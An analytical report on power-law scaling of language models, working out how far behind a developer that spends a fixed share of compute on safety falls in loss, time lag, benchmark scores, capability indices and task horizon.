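# Power-law scaling and the capability gap of a developer that spends a constant share of compute on safety

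## The question and the quantities it needs

An AI developer that sets aside a fixed share of its compute for safety has less left for training models than a rival that sets aside none. Compute here means the arithmetic that chips carry out, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose one developer uses 20 percent of its compute for safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and another uses none, but the two are otherwise identical, with the same chips, staff, methods and budget. How far behind is the developer that does safety work after one year, and after five?

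A developer that sets aside a fifth of its compute for safety, while its total compute grows as fast as its rival's, trains with 0.8 of its rival's compute in year one and still with 0.8 in year five. The shortfall would compound if safety cut a fifth off the factor by which the developer's compute grows each year. The developer would then have 0.8 of its rival's compute after one year and 0.8^5, about a third, after five (author's arithmetic). Even a steady 20 percent shortfall in compute does not make a model 20 percent worse, because performance does not rise in proportion to compute. Two questions remain open: how much capability the developer loses by training with 0.8 of its rival's compute, and whether the ratio stays at 0.8.

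### Loss and the power law

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve these predictions. The compute required, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP (author's arithmetic).

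A model's performance is usually measured by its loss, and a lower loss is better. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a test text is the average over its tokens, measured in nats per token. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it a tenth has a loss of 2.30.

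Across a very wide range of model sizes, the loss follows a simple curve:

L = L0 + A·C^(−α)

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a paper on how far small developers can keep up with large ones, uses L0 = 1.7, A = 1070 and α = 0.155, with C in FLOP. These constants are enough to show what each term does. This report's author calculated the figures derived from them here.

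L0 is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the example of the first token of a text. Nothing comes before it, so the best a model can do is learn how often each token occurs, and it will still usually give the actual token a low probability. With the constants above, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 1.90. Multiplying its compute by 100,000 lowers the loss only to 1.73.

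The reducible loss, A·C^(−α), is 0.204 nats at 10^24 FLOP and 0.143 nats at 10^25 FLOP. It is the only part of the loss that the two developers are competing to reduce.

The scaling exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows. With α = 0.155, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.70, and doubling the compute multiplies it by 0.90, whatever the starting point. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply it by only 0.89. Returns diminish steeply in either case. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a sequel to the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, that halving the reducible loss at α = 0.155 takes roughly 90 times the compute.

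### Where the law comes from

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power of each of model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their compute law had an exponent of about 0.05 and set no lower limit on the loss, though they noted that the curve would have to flatten before reaching zero.

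Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) added a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a loss with three terms. The first is a floor of 1.69, which they identified with the unpredictability of natural text. The second shrinks as the model grows, with exponent 0.34, and the third shrinks as the training data grow, with exponent 0.28. They concluded that a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and the data in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Researchers have since called this scaling law the Chinchilla law.

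The compute law follows from the three-term version. For a given C, some split between model size and data gives the lowest loss. At that split, the size and data terms both fall as C^(−pq/(p+q)), where p is the size exponent and q is the data exponent, so they combine into a single reducible term with α = pq/(p+q). Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, give α = 0.155.

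That is three times the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, but most of the gap comes from differences in what the two studies measured and how. Kaplan's exponent describes the total loss, while Hoffmann's describes only the part above the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also uses this distinction to explain the discrepancy. With the constants above, the total loss falls from 2.55 to 2.29 between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, which gives an exponent of about 0.046 if one assumes no floor (author's arithmetic). Pearce and Song found two further causes. Kaplan and colleagues worked with small models, and they left out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, which are a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law under Kaplan's conditions, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

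Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake in their fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours in a published chart, then fitted the same formula again. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69 and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. The refit raises α from 0.155 to 0.178. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged its errors over the data points instead of summing them, and rounding in the published figures added to the discrepancy.

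This changes little in the comparison between the two developers. A doubling of compute removes about 12 percent of the reducible loss instead of 10 (author's arithmetic). The floor changes more, leaving a model with a loss of 2.0 only 0.18 nats to gain instead of 0.31, but both developers face the same floor, so it cancels in the difference between their losses.

Researchers still dispute whether α depends on the data. The position paper *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that general features of today's models fix α at 1/6, or about 0.167, and that the details of data and architecture change only the coefficient A. The more common view, as Liu and Gore acknowledge, is that α comes from patterns in the data and would change with them. Their value falls between the two Chinchilla estimates, so the numbers here do not depend on which view is correct.

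The shape of the curve is less certain at its ends. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curvature that their formula leaves out. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that researchers calibrated the formula for training in which data is plentiful and the model sees it only once, and *Skaling* (2026) adds an exponent that lets model size and data interact. The plain version is still in ordinary use. For example, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) has the same floor plus the same power of compute.

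### The compute penalty

The compute penalty, τ, is the fraction of a developer's compute that it cannot use for capability because of safety. Its usable compute is the remainder, (1 − τ) times the total. With τ = 0.2 and a total of 10^25 FLOP, usable compute is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If a second developer has the same total and no penalty, the ratio of the first developer's total compute to the second's is 1, but the ratio of their usable compute is 0.8, so it matters which ratio a claim is about.

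τ is not quite the same thing as the safety budget. If some of the safety work also makes the model more useful, the penalty is smaller than the budget; if safety rules leave chips idle or slow a training run down, it is larger. (What actual measures cost is a separate question, for a later section.) The power law also concerns the compute that goes into training a model, whereas τ applies to everything the developer has. The simplest way to join them is to suppose that both developers put the same share of their usable compute into training.

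A better training method can reach the same loss with fewer operations, which has the same effect as having more chips. Effective compute counts such gains by multiplying compute by the improvement from algorithms and data. Gundlach and colleagues take estimates from the literature that training compute grew fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022 and that algorithms added a 2.8-fold yearly gain. Together these multiply effective compute by 14 a year (author's arithmetic). If both developers have the same algorithms, after a year the safety-spending one reaches 11.2 times the rival's starting level and the rival reaches 14 times that level, so the ratio is still 0.8.

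Treating better algorithms as extra compute implicitly assumes that they lower A and leave the exponent α unchanged. This fits Liu and Gore's view, but Fogelson and colleagues cite recent work in which much of the algorithmic progress raises α, so developers with more compute gain more from the same idea.

### Three things called "the gap"

When people say that one developer is behind another, they may mean the difference between their scores on the same date, the ratio of those scores, or the time lag, which is how much later one developer reaches the same level as the other. These measures can behave quite differently in the same race.

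Suppose the rival's score on an invented test starts at 10 and doubles every year, and the safety-spending developer always scores 80 percent as high.

| Year | Rival | Safety-spending developer | Difference | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.9 months |
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.9 months |
| 5 | 320 | 256 | 64 | 0.8 | 3.9 months |

(Invented scores; author's arithmetic.)

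In this table, the difference grows 32-fold in five years, while the ratio and the lag stay constant. Whether the gap is growing therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

The same models can also be scored by the number of doublings above 1. Over the five years, the rival's score then goes from 3.32 to 8.32 and the other developer's from 3.00 to 8.00. The difference stays at 0.32, while the ratio, which was constant on the original scale, rises from 0.90 to 0.96. Only the lag is the same on both scales, because changing the scale doesn't change the date on which one developer matches the other's earlier performance. But the lag does depend on the pace of progress. If the original scores took two years to double, the same ratio of 0.8 between them would mean a lag of 7.7 months (author's arithmetic).

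Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the point with the task horizon, a measure in real use. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They draw one stylised trend for the most advanced models and a slower one for models on a small budget. The advanced models keep their lead in task horizon, but the small-budget models catch up in the chance of success on tasks of a given length, because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. Fogelson and colleagues also remark that cheaper models with openly published parameters have matched expensive proprietary ones after a delay that is often under a year. This is a lag in time, which alone doesn't show whether a difference in scores is growing or shrinking.

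### The baseline case

In the baseline case, the rival's effective compute at year t is C0·g^t·m(t), where C0 is its starting compute, g is the yearly growth factor and m(t) is the gain from better algorithms. The safety-spending developer has (1 − τ) times that amount, so the ratio between them is 1 − τ at every date, which gives the constant 0.8. This result depends on five assumptions, which later sections drop where there is reason to.

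1. Both developers start with the same total compute.
2. Their total compute grows at the same rate. If the rival's grew fivefold a year and the other's fourfold, the compounding answer from the beginning would be correct after all, and the ratio would be down to a third after five years.
3. Better algorithms and data reach both developers at once. Fogelson and colleagues simplify in the same way, and concede that a leading company may keep its best ideas to itself.
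4. The penalty is a constant fraction. Some safety work could cost the same amount whatever the size of the model, in which case τ would shrink as compute grew, and other work might grow faster than the models do.
5. Capability has no effect on funding. This is probably the least realistic of the five. Compute costs money, and as Fogelson and colleagues observe, its growth can continue only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense. If customers pay less for a slightly weaker model, the developer that sells it can afford less compute the following year, and then the second assumption fails as well.

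## Two developers on the same loss curve

In the baseline case the two developers have equal total compute, and the safety-spending one has (1 − τ) times its rival's usable compute. Both are on the curve L = L0 + A·C^(−α). If the rival trains with C, its reducible loss is A·C^(−α), and the safety-spending developer's is

A·[(1 − τ)·C]^(−α) = (1 − τ)^(−α) · A·C^(−α)

The right-hand side is the rival's reducible loss times a multiplier, (1 − τ)^(−α), that does not depend on C. With τ = 0.2 and α = 0.155, the multiplier is 0.8^(−0.155), or 1.035. The safety-spending developer's reducible loss is therefore 3.5 percent higher than its rival's, and it stays 3.5 percent higher if both developers' compute grows a thousandfold.

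Subtracting the rival's loss gives the difference in nats:

[(1 − τ)^(−α) − 1] · A·C^(−α)

The bracket stays at 0.035. Everything after it is the rival's reducible loss, which falls as compute grows, so the difference falls with it. The constants that Gundlach and colleagues use (A = 1070, α = 0.155, floor 1.7) give these values:

| Rival's usable compute (FLOP) | Rival's reducible loss | Safety-spending developer's reducible loss | Difference (nats) | Ratio |
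|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.2039 | 0.2111 | 0.0072 | 1.035 |
| 10^26 | 0.0999 | 0.1034 | 0.0035 | 1.035 |
| 10^28 | 0.0489 | 0.0506 | 0.0017 | 1.035 |

(Author's arithmetic.)

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the difference. If compute grew fivefold a year, the two developers would go from the top row to the bottom one in a little under six years (author's arithmetic).

At 10^24 FLOP, the two developers' models have total losses of 1.904 and 1.911, less than half a percent apart. The difference of 0.0072 nats means the weaker model gives the correct next token a probability about 0.7 percent lower, on a geometric average, than the stronger model (author's arithmetic).

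The multiplier is easy to work out for other penalties and exponents. The table shows how much higher the safety-spending developer's loss is:

| Exponent α | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 (original Chinchilla fit) | 0.8% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| 0.178 (corrected Chinchilla fit) | 0.9% | 4.1% | 13.1% |
| 0.05 (Kaplan and colleagues, total loss) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.5% |

(Author's arithmetic.)

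For small penalties, the excess loss is close to α times τ. It rises faster than that for large ones, so a developer that gives up half its compute has about three times the excess loss of one that gives up a fifth.

The smaller exponent in the bottom row does not mean a smaller gap, because Kaplan and colleagues' 1.1 percent applies to the whole loss, while the 3.5 percent applies only to the part above the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* gives the constants of the Kaplan fit. With those, a 20 percent penalty raises the loss by about 0.019 nats at 10^24 FLOP and 0.012 at 10^28 (author's arithmetic). The gap shrinks slowly, and at 10^28 it is about seven times what the Chinchilla constants give. Pearce and Song recommend including a floor, which is a good reason to prefer the smaller Chinchilla numbers at large scale, though those numbers depend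 on the floor being real.

### The time lag

The same shortfall looks different in time. Let G be the factor by which each developer's effective compute grows in a year, and E the rival's effective compute at the start. At date t the rival has E·G^t. At a later date t + Δ the safety-spending developer has (1 − τ)·E·G^(t+Δ). It has caught up with the rival's earlier position when the two are equal, so

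(1 − τ)·G^Δ = 1, and therefore Δ = ln(1/(1 − τ)) / ln G

The numerator is the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, and the denominator is the continuous growth rate. With τ = 0.2, the safety-spending developer needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times its present compute to match its rival's current capability. The lag is the time its compute takes to grow by 25 percent.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 |
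|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (compute only, slow) | 27 days | 118 days | 365 days |
| 5× (compute only) | 12 days | 51 days | 157 days |
| 15× (5× compute, 3× algorithms) | 7 days | 30 days | 93 days |

(Author's arithmetic.)

Slower growth lengthens the lag because the safety-spending developer still needs 25 percent more compute to reach its rival's current level, and takes longer to get it. The loss difference also shrinks more slowly. Starting from 0.0072 nats at 10^24 FLOP, it falls to 0.0021 nats after five years if compute grows fivefold a year, but only to 0.0042 if compute doubles each year (author's arithmetic). The lag can be very long even when the loss difference is very small. If growth stopped at 10^24 FLOP, the loss difference would stay at 0.0072 nats, but the lag would be infinite because the safety-spending developer would never reach its rival's level.

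The lag formula does not contain A, α or L0, so any curve on which more effective compute gives lower loss will produce the same lag. On a given date, the safety-spending developer has the loss that its rival had 51 days earlier (in the 5× case), and the gap in loss between them equals the rival's improvement over those 51 days. The gap is small when loss is falling slowly.

Real developers release models at intervals. Depending on the timing of those releases, a 51-day lag could go unnoticed, or it could make one developer miss a release window and look a whole model generation behind for a few months.

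### Checking the growth rates

Data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, support the fivefold figure for compute as a long-run average. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), as updated in November 2026, still showed training compute for the most advanced language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold, which would put the lag at 59 days for fourfold growth and 45 days for sixfold (author's arithmetic).

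Growth in training compute shows signs of slowing. The same dashboard shows the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, and at 2.5-fold growth the lag would be 89 days (author's arithmetic). Part of the fivefold trend also comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that run times have grown 1.4-fold a year and will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027 (90 percent interval 2025 to 2029). Without that contribution, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold and the lag would be 64 days (author's arithmetic), unless developers made up for it with more chips. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post, notes that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth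 in training compute, which doesn't fit well with a steady fivefold trend.

The rate for algorithms and data is far less certain. The threefold yearly figure comes from research on models released between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates 16-fold to 60-fold. That range measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models, so the range may overstate the rate for two leading developers who are close together. A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and says the guess might change from one day to the next. Combined with fivefold annual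 growth in compute, tenfold gives a lag of 21 days, twofold gives 35 days and fiftyfold gives 15 days (author's arithmetic).

A lower figure comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which uses 809 language models to separate the effects of compute, improvements shared by all developers, and each developer's own methods. The shared improvements multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of the study's first and last periods (author's arithmetic). This estimate is the most useful here because the lag formula assumes gains that reach both developers.

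The 21-day figure could be too short because some improvements help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), cited in Epoch AI's newsletter, compares a modern transformer (the network design behind today's language models) with an LSTM, an older type. The transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If part of the measured tenfold yearly gain comes from using existing designs at larger scale, then growth in compute produced that part, and the formula should not count it again. The lag would then be closer to 51 days than to 21. It would also be more sensitive to a slowdown in compute growth, since some of the apparent progress in software would slow as well.

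This analysis assumes that the developers are equally efficient, but real developers differ. Mertens and colleagues found that even within a single developer, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. Part of that spread must come from specialised models and imperfect data. Still, a developer needs only a 1.25-fold advantage in efficiency to cancel a 20 percent penalty. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences to compute, so greater efficiency is less able to offset the penalty there than it is for small models.

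### How uncertain the fitted curve is

Researchers estimate the loss curve from training runs much smaller than the ones they want to predict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the power law as a local empirical model and warns that the slope can differ between experimental regimes. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the original runs, and that errors in the floor are linked to errors in A and α.

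The refit of the Chinchilla data by Besiroglu and colleagues shows roughly how large these errors are. Its standard error on the floor is 0.03 nats, about four times the difference between the two developers at 10^24 FLOP, but the floor cancels out of the comparison. The exponents for model size and data each have a standard error of about 0.02. If those errors were independent, α would be 0.178 with a standard error of 0.007, and a range of two standard errors either way would put the safety-spending developer's reducible loss 3.7 to 4.4 percent above its rival's. The refit also changes the difference in loss to 0.0058 nats at 10^24 FLOP and 0.0011 nats at 10^28 (author's arithmetic).

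These error bars are much wider than the original ones. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points directly from the published figure, repeated the fit and got an interval about 0.045 wide, close to what Besiroglu and colleagues found.

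Even honestly reported error bars may be too narrow. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other parameter values that fitted each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread reflects poor optimisation, because the standard procedure had missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 percent. But in an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1 percent of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

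Forecasts of real models' losses have varied in accuracy. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. *Meta Models* (2026) used Delphi, a family of 88 training runs that share one recipe. A Chinchilla curve fitted to the 81 smaller runs missed the losses of the seven larger ones by 0.149 nats on average, while the Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018. On the single largest run, at 10^23 FLOP, the best method in the comparison missed by 0.032 nats. The predicted difference between the two developers at that scale is about 0.010 nats (author's arithmetic). The comparison is rough because the losses come from different test texts, but nobody could detect a 20 percent compute penalty by checking one developer's model against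 a forecast.

Most of this uncertainty matters less when comparing two developers, because if the true curve is higher than expected, it is higher for both. The lag doesn't depend on the fit, and the ratio depends only on the exponent. The difference in nats is the least reliable of the three, because it is affected by any error in A, α or the functional form.

### If data run short or the curve bends

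The Chinchilla law assumes that the stock of text grows along with the model. If both developers instead run out of text at 15 trillion tokens and spend all further compute on larger models, the data term stops falling and becomes a second floor under both developers' loss. With the original Chinchilla constants, the safety-spending developer's reducible loss is then 2.5 percent higher than its rival's at 10^26 FLOP and only 0.7 percent higher at 10^28, whereas the ratio was constant in the baseline. The difference in nats falls from 0.0026 to 0.0005 (author's arithmetic).

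In practice developers would train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) sets out a version of the law that counts unique tokens and repetitions separately, and gives diminishing value to parameters beyond what the unique data can support. These diminishing returns make extra compute less valuable, so a developer with less compute is at less of a disadvantage. The disadvantage could grow, though, if developers make up for a data shortage by generating new training text with their own models. Generating text also takes compute, so a developer that spends a share of its compute on safety would have less for both data and training.

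A bend in the curve has a similar effect to a change of exponent. Zhao and Ren (2026) argue in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* that loss at realistic budgets is a sum of several power-law terms, so its slope changes gradually with scale. In a sum of positive terms, those with large exponents shrink fastest, and those with small exponents come to dominate. In an invented example, two terms with exponents of 0.2 and 0.1 are equal at 10^24 FLOP. The safety-spending developer's reducible loss is 3.4 percent above its rival's at that budget, and the gap narrows only slightly, to 2.9 percent at 10^28 FLOP (author's arithmetic).

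The curve could also steepen. If a new method raised α from 0.155 to 0.178 for both developers, the excess would rise from 3.5 to 4.1 percent. A sudden steep stretch would matter more, since the rival would reach it first and hold the advantage for the length of the lag. Zhao and Ren also explain why small experiments are unlikely to give much warning. Over a narrow range of model sizes, several power-law terms look so similar that ordinary noise can make the fit very inaccurate.

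### What a difference in loss leaves out

It is hard to say what 0.0072 nats would mean to a user. One way to interpret it, from Gundlach and colleagues, is to ask how many tokens of text an ideal observer needs to pick the better predictor with a 5 percent chance of error. The observer sees the probabilities that both models gave to each token. Their formula gives about 370 tokens for the two developers at 10^24 FLOP, 750 at 10^26 and 1,540 at 10^28 (author's arithmetic). The models become harder to tell apart as both grow, though even 1,540 tokens is only a few pages of text.

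The difference of 0.0072 nats is an average over ordinary text, so it can hide much larger differences on particular tokens. If all of it came from one token in a hundred, the weaker model would give the right answer on those tokens about half the probability that the stronger one gives it. If it came from one token in a thousand, the probability would be about 1,300 times lower (author's arithmetic), and the weaker model would lack some skill that the stronger one has. The scaling law doesn't specify how the difference is spread across tokens. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that most capabilities improve steadily as loss falls, but they give arithmetic as a case where a small set of tokens depends on having learned a whole body of rules.

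They see the same danger in competition. When two models trade against each other, or attack and defend the same computer system, the contests take place in exactly the situations where one model is weaker, and a slight edge can decide most of them. They are also unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, or to training on text that models have generated. Both change what a model learns, so loss on a fixed body of human text may no longer track what the compute improves.

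Forecasts of other measures that rely on predicted loss can also be unreliable. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested forecasts of benchmark accuracy that first predict loss from compute, then accuracy from loss. The second step fitted well, but the first became inaccurate once the forecast had to cover enough new models, and this made the accuracy predictions inaccurate too.

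## The same penalty measured by benchmarks, capability indices and task length

People usually compare models by test scores, rankings and the length of the tasks the models can finish, rather than by loss. The gap produced by a compute ratio of 0.8 looks different on each measure, but the same rule applies to all of them.

Let C be a developer's usable effective compute, and let P be its model's score, plotted against ln C. On that axis the safety-spending developer sits a distance ln(1/(1 − τ)) to the left of its rival. For τ = 0.2 the distance is 0.223. The gap is whatever the score gains over that distance:

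gap = P(ln C) − P(ln C − 0.223) ≈ 0.223 × (slope of P against ln C)

The approximation is good as long as the curve is nearly straight over such a short distance. As compute grows, both developers move right at the same pace and stay 0.223 apart, so the gap changes only if the slope does. The gap closes if the slope falls to zero, stays fixed if the slope is constant and widens if the slope keeps rising.

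| Measure | Dependence on compute | Slope against ln C | Gap at a constant ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Power law above a floor | Falls to zero | Closes |
| Benchmark accuracy | S-shaped in ln C | Rises, then falls to zero | Opens, then closes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly linear in ln C | Constant | Stays fixed |
| Task horizon | Roughly a power of C | Rises with the horizon | Widens in hours, fixed as a ratio |

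A measure doesn't need a ceiling for the gap to close. A score that grew with the square root of ln C would rise forever, but ever more slowly, and the gap would shrink towards zero. (The conditions differ when two developers' compute grows at different rates, which a later section takes up.)

### Benchmark accuracy

Most benchmark scores are the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, so they can't go below 0 or above 100. Fogelson and colleagues report that Owen (2024) fitted S-shaped curves relating the logarithm of compute to scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two large collections of test questions.

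Fogelson and colleagues also offer an explanation for the shape. Suppose that a correct answer requires T tokens in a row to be right, and that the chance of getting each one right is e^(−R), where R is the reducible loss. If the tokens are independent, then

accuracy = e^(−T·R) = e^(−T·A·C^(−α))

A 20 percent penalty raises the reducible loss by 3.5 percent, so the safety-spending developer's accuracy is its rival's accuracy raised to the power 1.035. T and A cancel, so the accuracy gap depends only on the rival's accuracy.

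| Rival's accuracy | Safety-spending developer's accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| 37% | 35.7% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 89.7% | 0.3 |
| 99% | 98.96% | 0.04 |

(Author's arithmetic, with α = 0.155.)

In this model the gap never exceeds 1.3 points on any benchmark. That is probably too small, because the same formula predicts implausibly slow progress. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, scores would take 4.7 years to rise from 20 to 80 percent (author's arithmetic). Scores on real benchmarks have often risen faster, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) remarks that benchmarks saturate more and more quickly. If scores rise steadily from 20 to 80 percent in one year, a developer that is 30 days behind trails by about 5 points during that year (author's arithmetic). For a benchmark that developers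 are trying to beat, 5 points is the better estimate, because it is based on how fast scores actually rise.

On either calculation the gap closes as accuracy nears 100 percent, although the weaker model still makes about 3.5 percent more errors than the stronger one. Fogelson and colleagues suggest counting "nines" of reliability instead, where 90 percent accuracy is one nine and 99 percent is two. That scale is linear in ln C once errors are rare, and the gap on it stays at about 0.015 of a nine. Someone who checks every answer anyway won't notice the difference, but if the stronger model makes 10,000 errors in a million unattended operations, the weaker one makes 10,350 (author's arithmetic).

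### Indices and ratings

A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models have nearly solved it. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which borrowed it from educational testing. It assigns each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, and uses an S-shaped curve to predict a score from the difference between them. It chooses the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. A new model that gets everything right on the old tests can still get a higher index from its results on harder ones.

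According to Fogelson and colleagues, the resulting index correlates strongly with the logarithm of training compute. If the relation is linear, a constant compute ratio produces a constant gap. At an illustrative pace of 15 points a year, a 30-day lag produces a gap of about 1.2 points (15 × 30/365), and the gap is still 1.2 points five years later. If effective compute grows only fivefold a year, the lag is 51 days and the gap is about 2.1 points (author's arithmetic).

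The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so a gap of 1.2 points means little by itself. The S-shaped curve makes the gap easier to interpret, because on any one benchmark a fixed difference in the index multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. The gap is easiest to see on a benchmark of medium difficulty and almost disappears on one that both developers have nearly solved. The straight-line fit is less certain than the arithmetic based on it. The models behind the correlation differ in age, data and methods as well as in compute, and the correlation could be strong even if the line bends at the high end.

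Elo ratings, which predict who will win a game, behave similarly. In Hex, Connect Four, chess and Go, as Fogelson and colleagues recount, a program's Elo rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of its compute. A constant compute ratio therefore means a constant Elo gap and a constant win rate between the two programs. If playing strength were simply proportional to compute, the rival's program would win 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56 percent, of its games against the safety-spending developer's program (author's arithmetic). Once no human could beat either program, games against people would no longer show the gap, but the rival's program would still win 56 percent of its games against the other.

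### The task horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the task horizon to compare models of very different ability. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which file is a shell script, take a person about a second, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts. Each task's length is the typical time of those who succeeded, or the researchers' estimate where no such time was available. AI models then tried the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve of success rate against task length for each model. A model's task horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%.

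Between 2019 and 2025 this 50 percent horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3, doubling every 207 days (95 percent interval 166 to 240). Progress has since sped up, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later METR revision, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update, along with a horizon of about one human work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

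An explanation of how small gains in accuracy could produce such growth comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives the horizon in steps:

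n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

With q = 0.5, a model that gets 99 percent of its steps right has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5 percent right has a horizon of 138 (author's arithmetic). The extra half a percentage point of accuracy halves the error rate, which doubles the horizon.

If ε falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute, H = k·C^γ, where γ is the horizon exponent. The safety-spending developer's horizon is then (1 − τ)^γ times its rival's at any value of C. The slope of H against ln C is γ·H, so the gap in hours grows in proportion to the horizon.

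Calculating from the time lag gives the same result. With a 30-day lag and a horizon that doubles every four months, the safety-spending developer is about a quarter of a doubling behind, so its horizon is 16 percent shorter than its rival's (2^(−30/122) ≈ 0.84). When the rival's horizon is 16 hours, the other developer's is 13.5 hours, a gap of 2.5 hours. Thirteen months later, the rival's horizon is 160 hours and the other developer's is 135 hours, a gap of 25 hours (author's arithmetic).

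Over the same thirteen months, the two models become harder to tell apart on any fixed task. On a 16-hour task, the rival's success rate rises from 50 to 88 percent and the other developer's from 46 to 86 percent, so the gap falls from 3.7 points to 1.7. These figures are the author's arithmetic, using METR's type of success curve and an 80 percent horizon one fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon.

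### How strongly compute lengthens the horizon

The size of the shortfall depends on γ. If the error per step fell exactly as reducible loss does, γ would equal α, or 0.155, and a 20 percent penalty would shorten the horizon by only 3.4 percent. The 16 percent shortfall estimated from the trend implies a γ of about 0.77 (author's arithmetic).

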